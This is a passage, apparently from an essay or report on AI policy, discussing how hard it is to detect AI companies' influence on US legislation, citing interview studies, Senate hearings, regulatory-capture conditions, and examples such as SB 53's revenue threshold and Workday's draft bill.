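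None of these methods detects influence on which ideas legislators consider. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, more than mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews show what informed people believe, but they cannot establish that a company changed a particular law. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight, where most participants represented the technology industry. They portrayed some approaches to regulation as infeasible or even anti-American.

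*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that industries are more likely to capture their regulators when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Legislators depend on companies for basic facts and sometimes for the numbers in their bills. SB 53's original $100 million revenue threshold, for example, came from Anthropic's transparency proposal.

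Comparing a bill's successive versions would not reveal that kind of influence, because the company's idea is already in the first version. Outsiders could compare Workday's private draft on automated decisions with the bills that followed only because The Record had obtained a copy.
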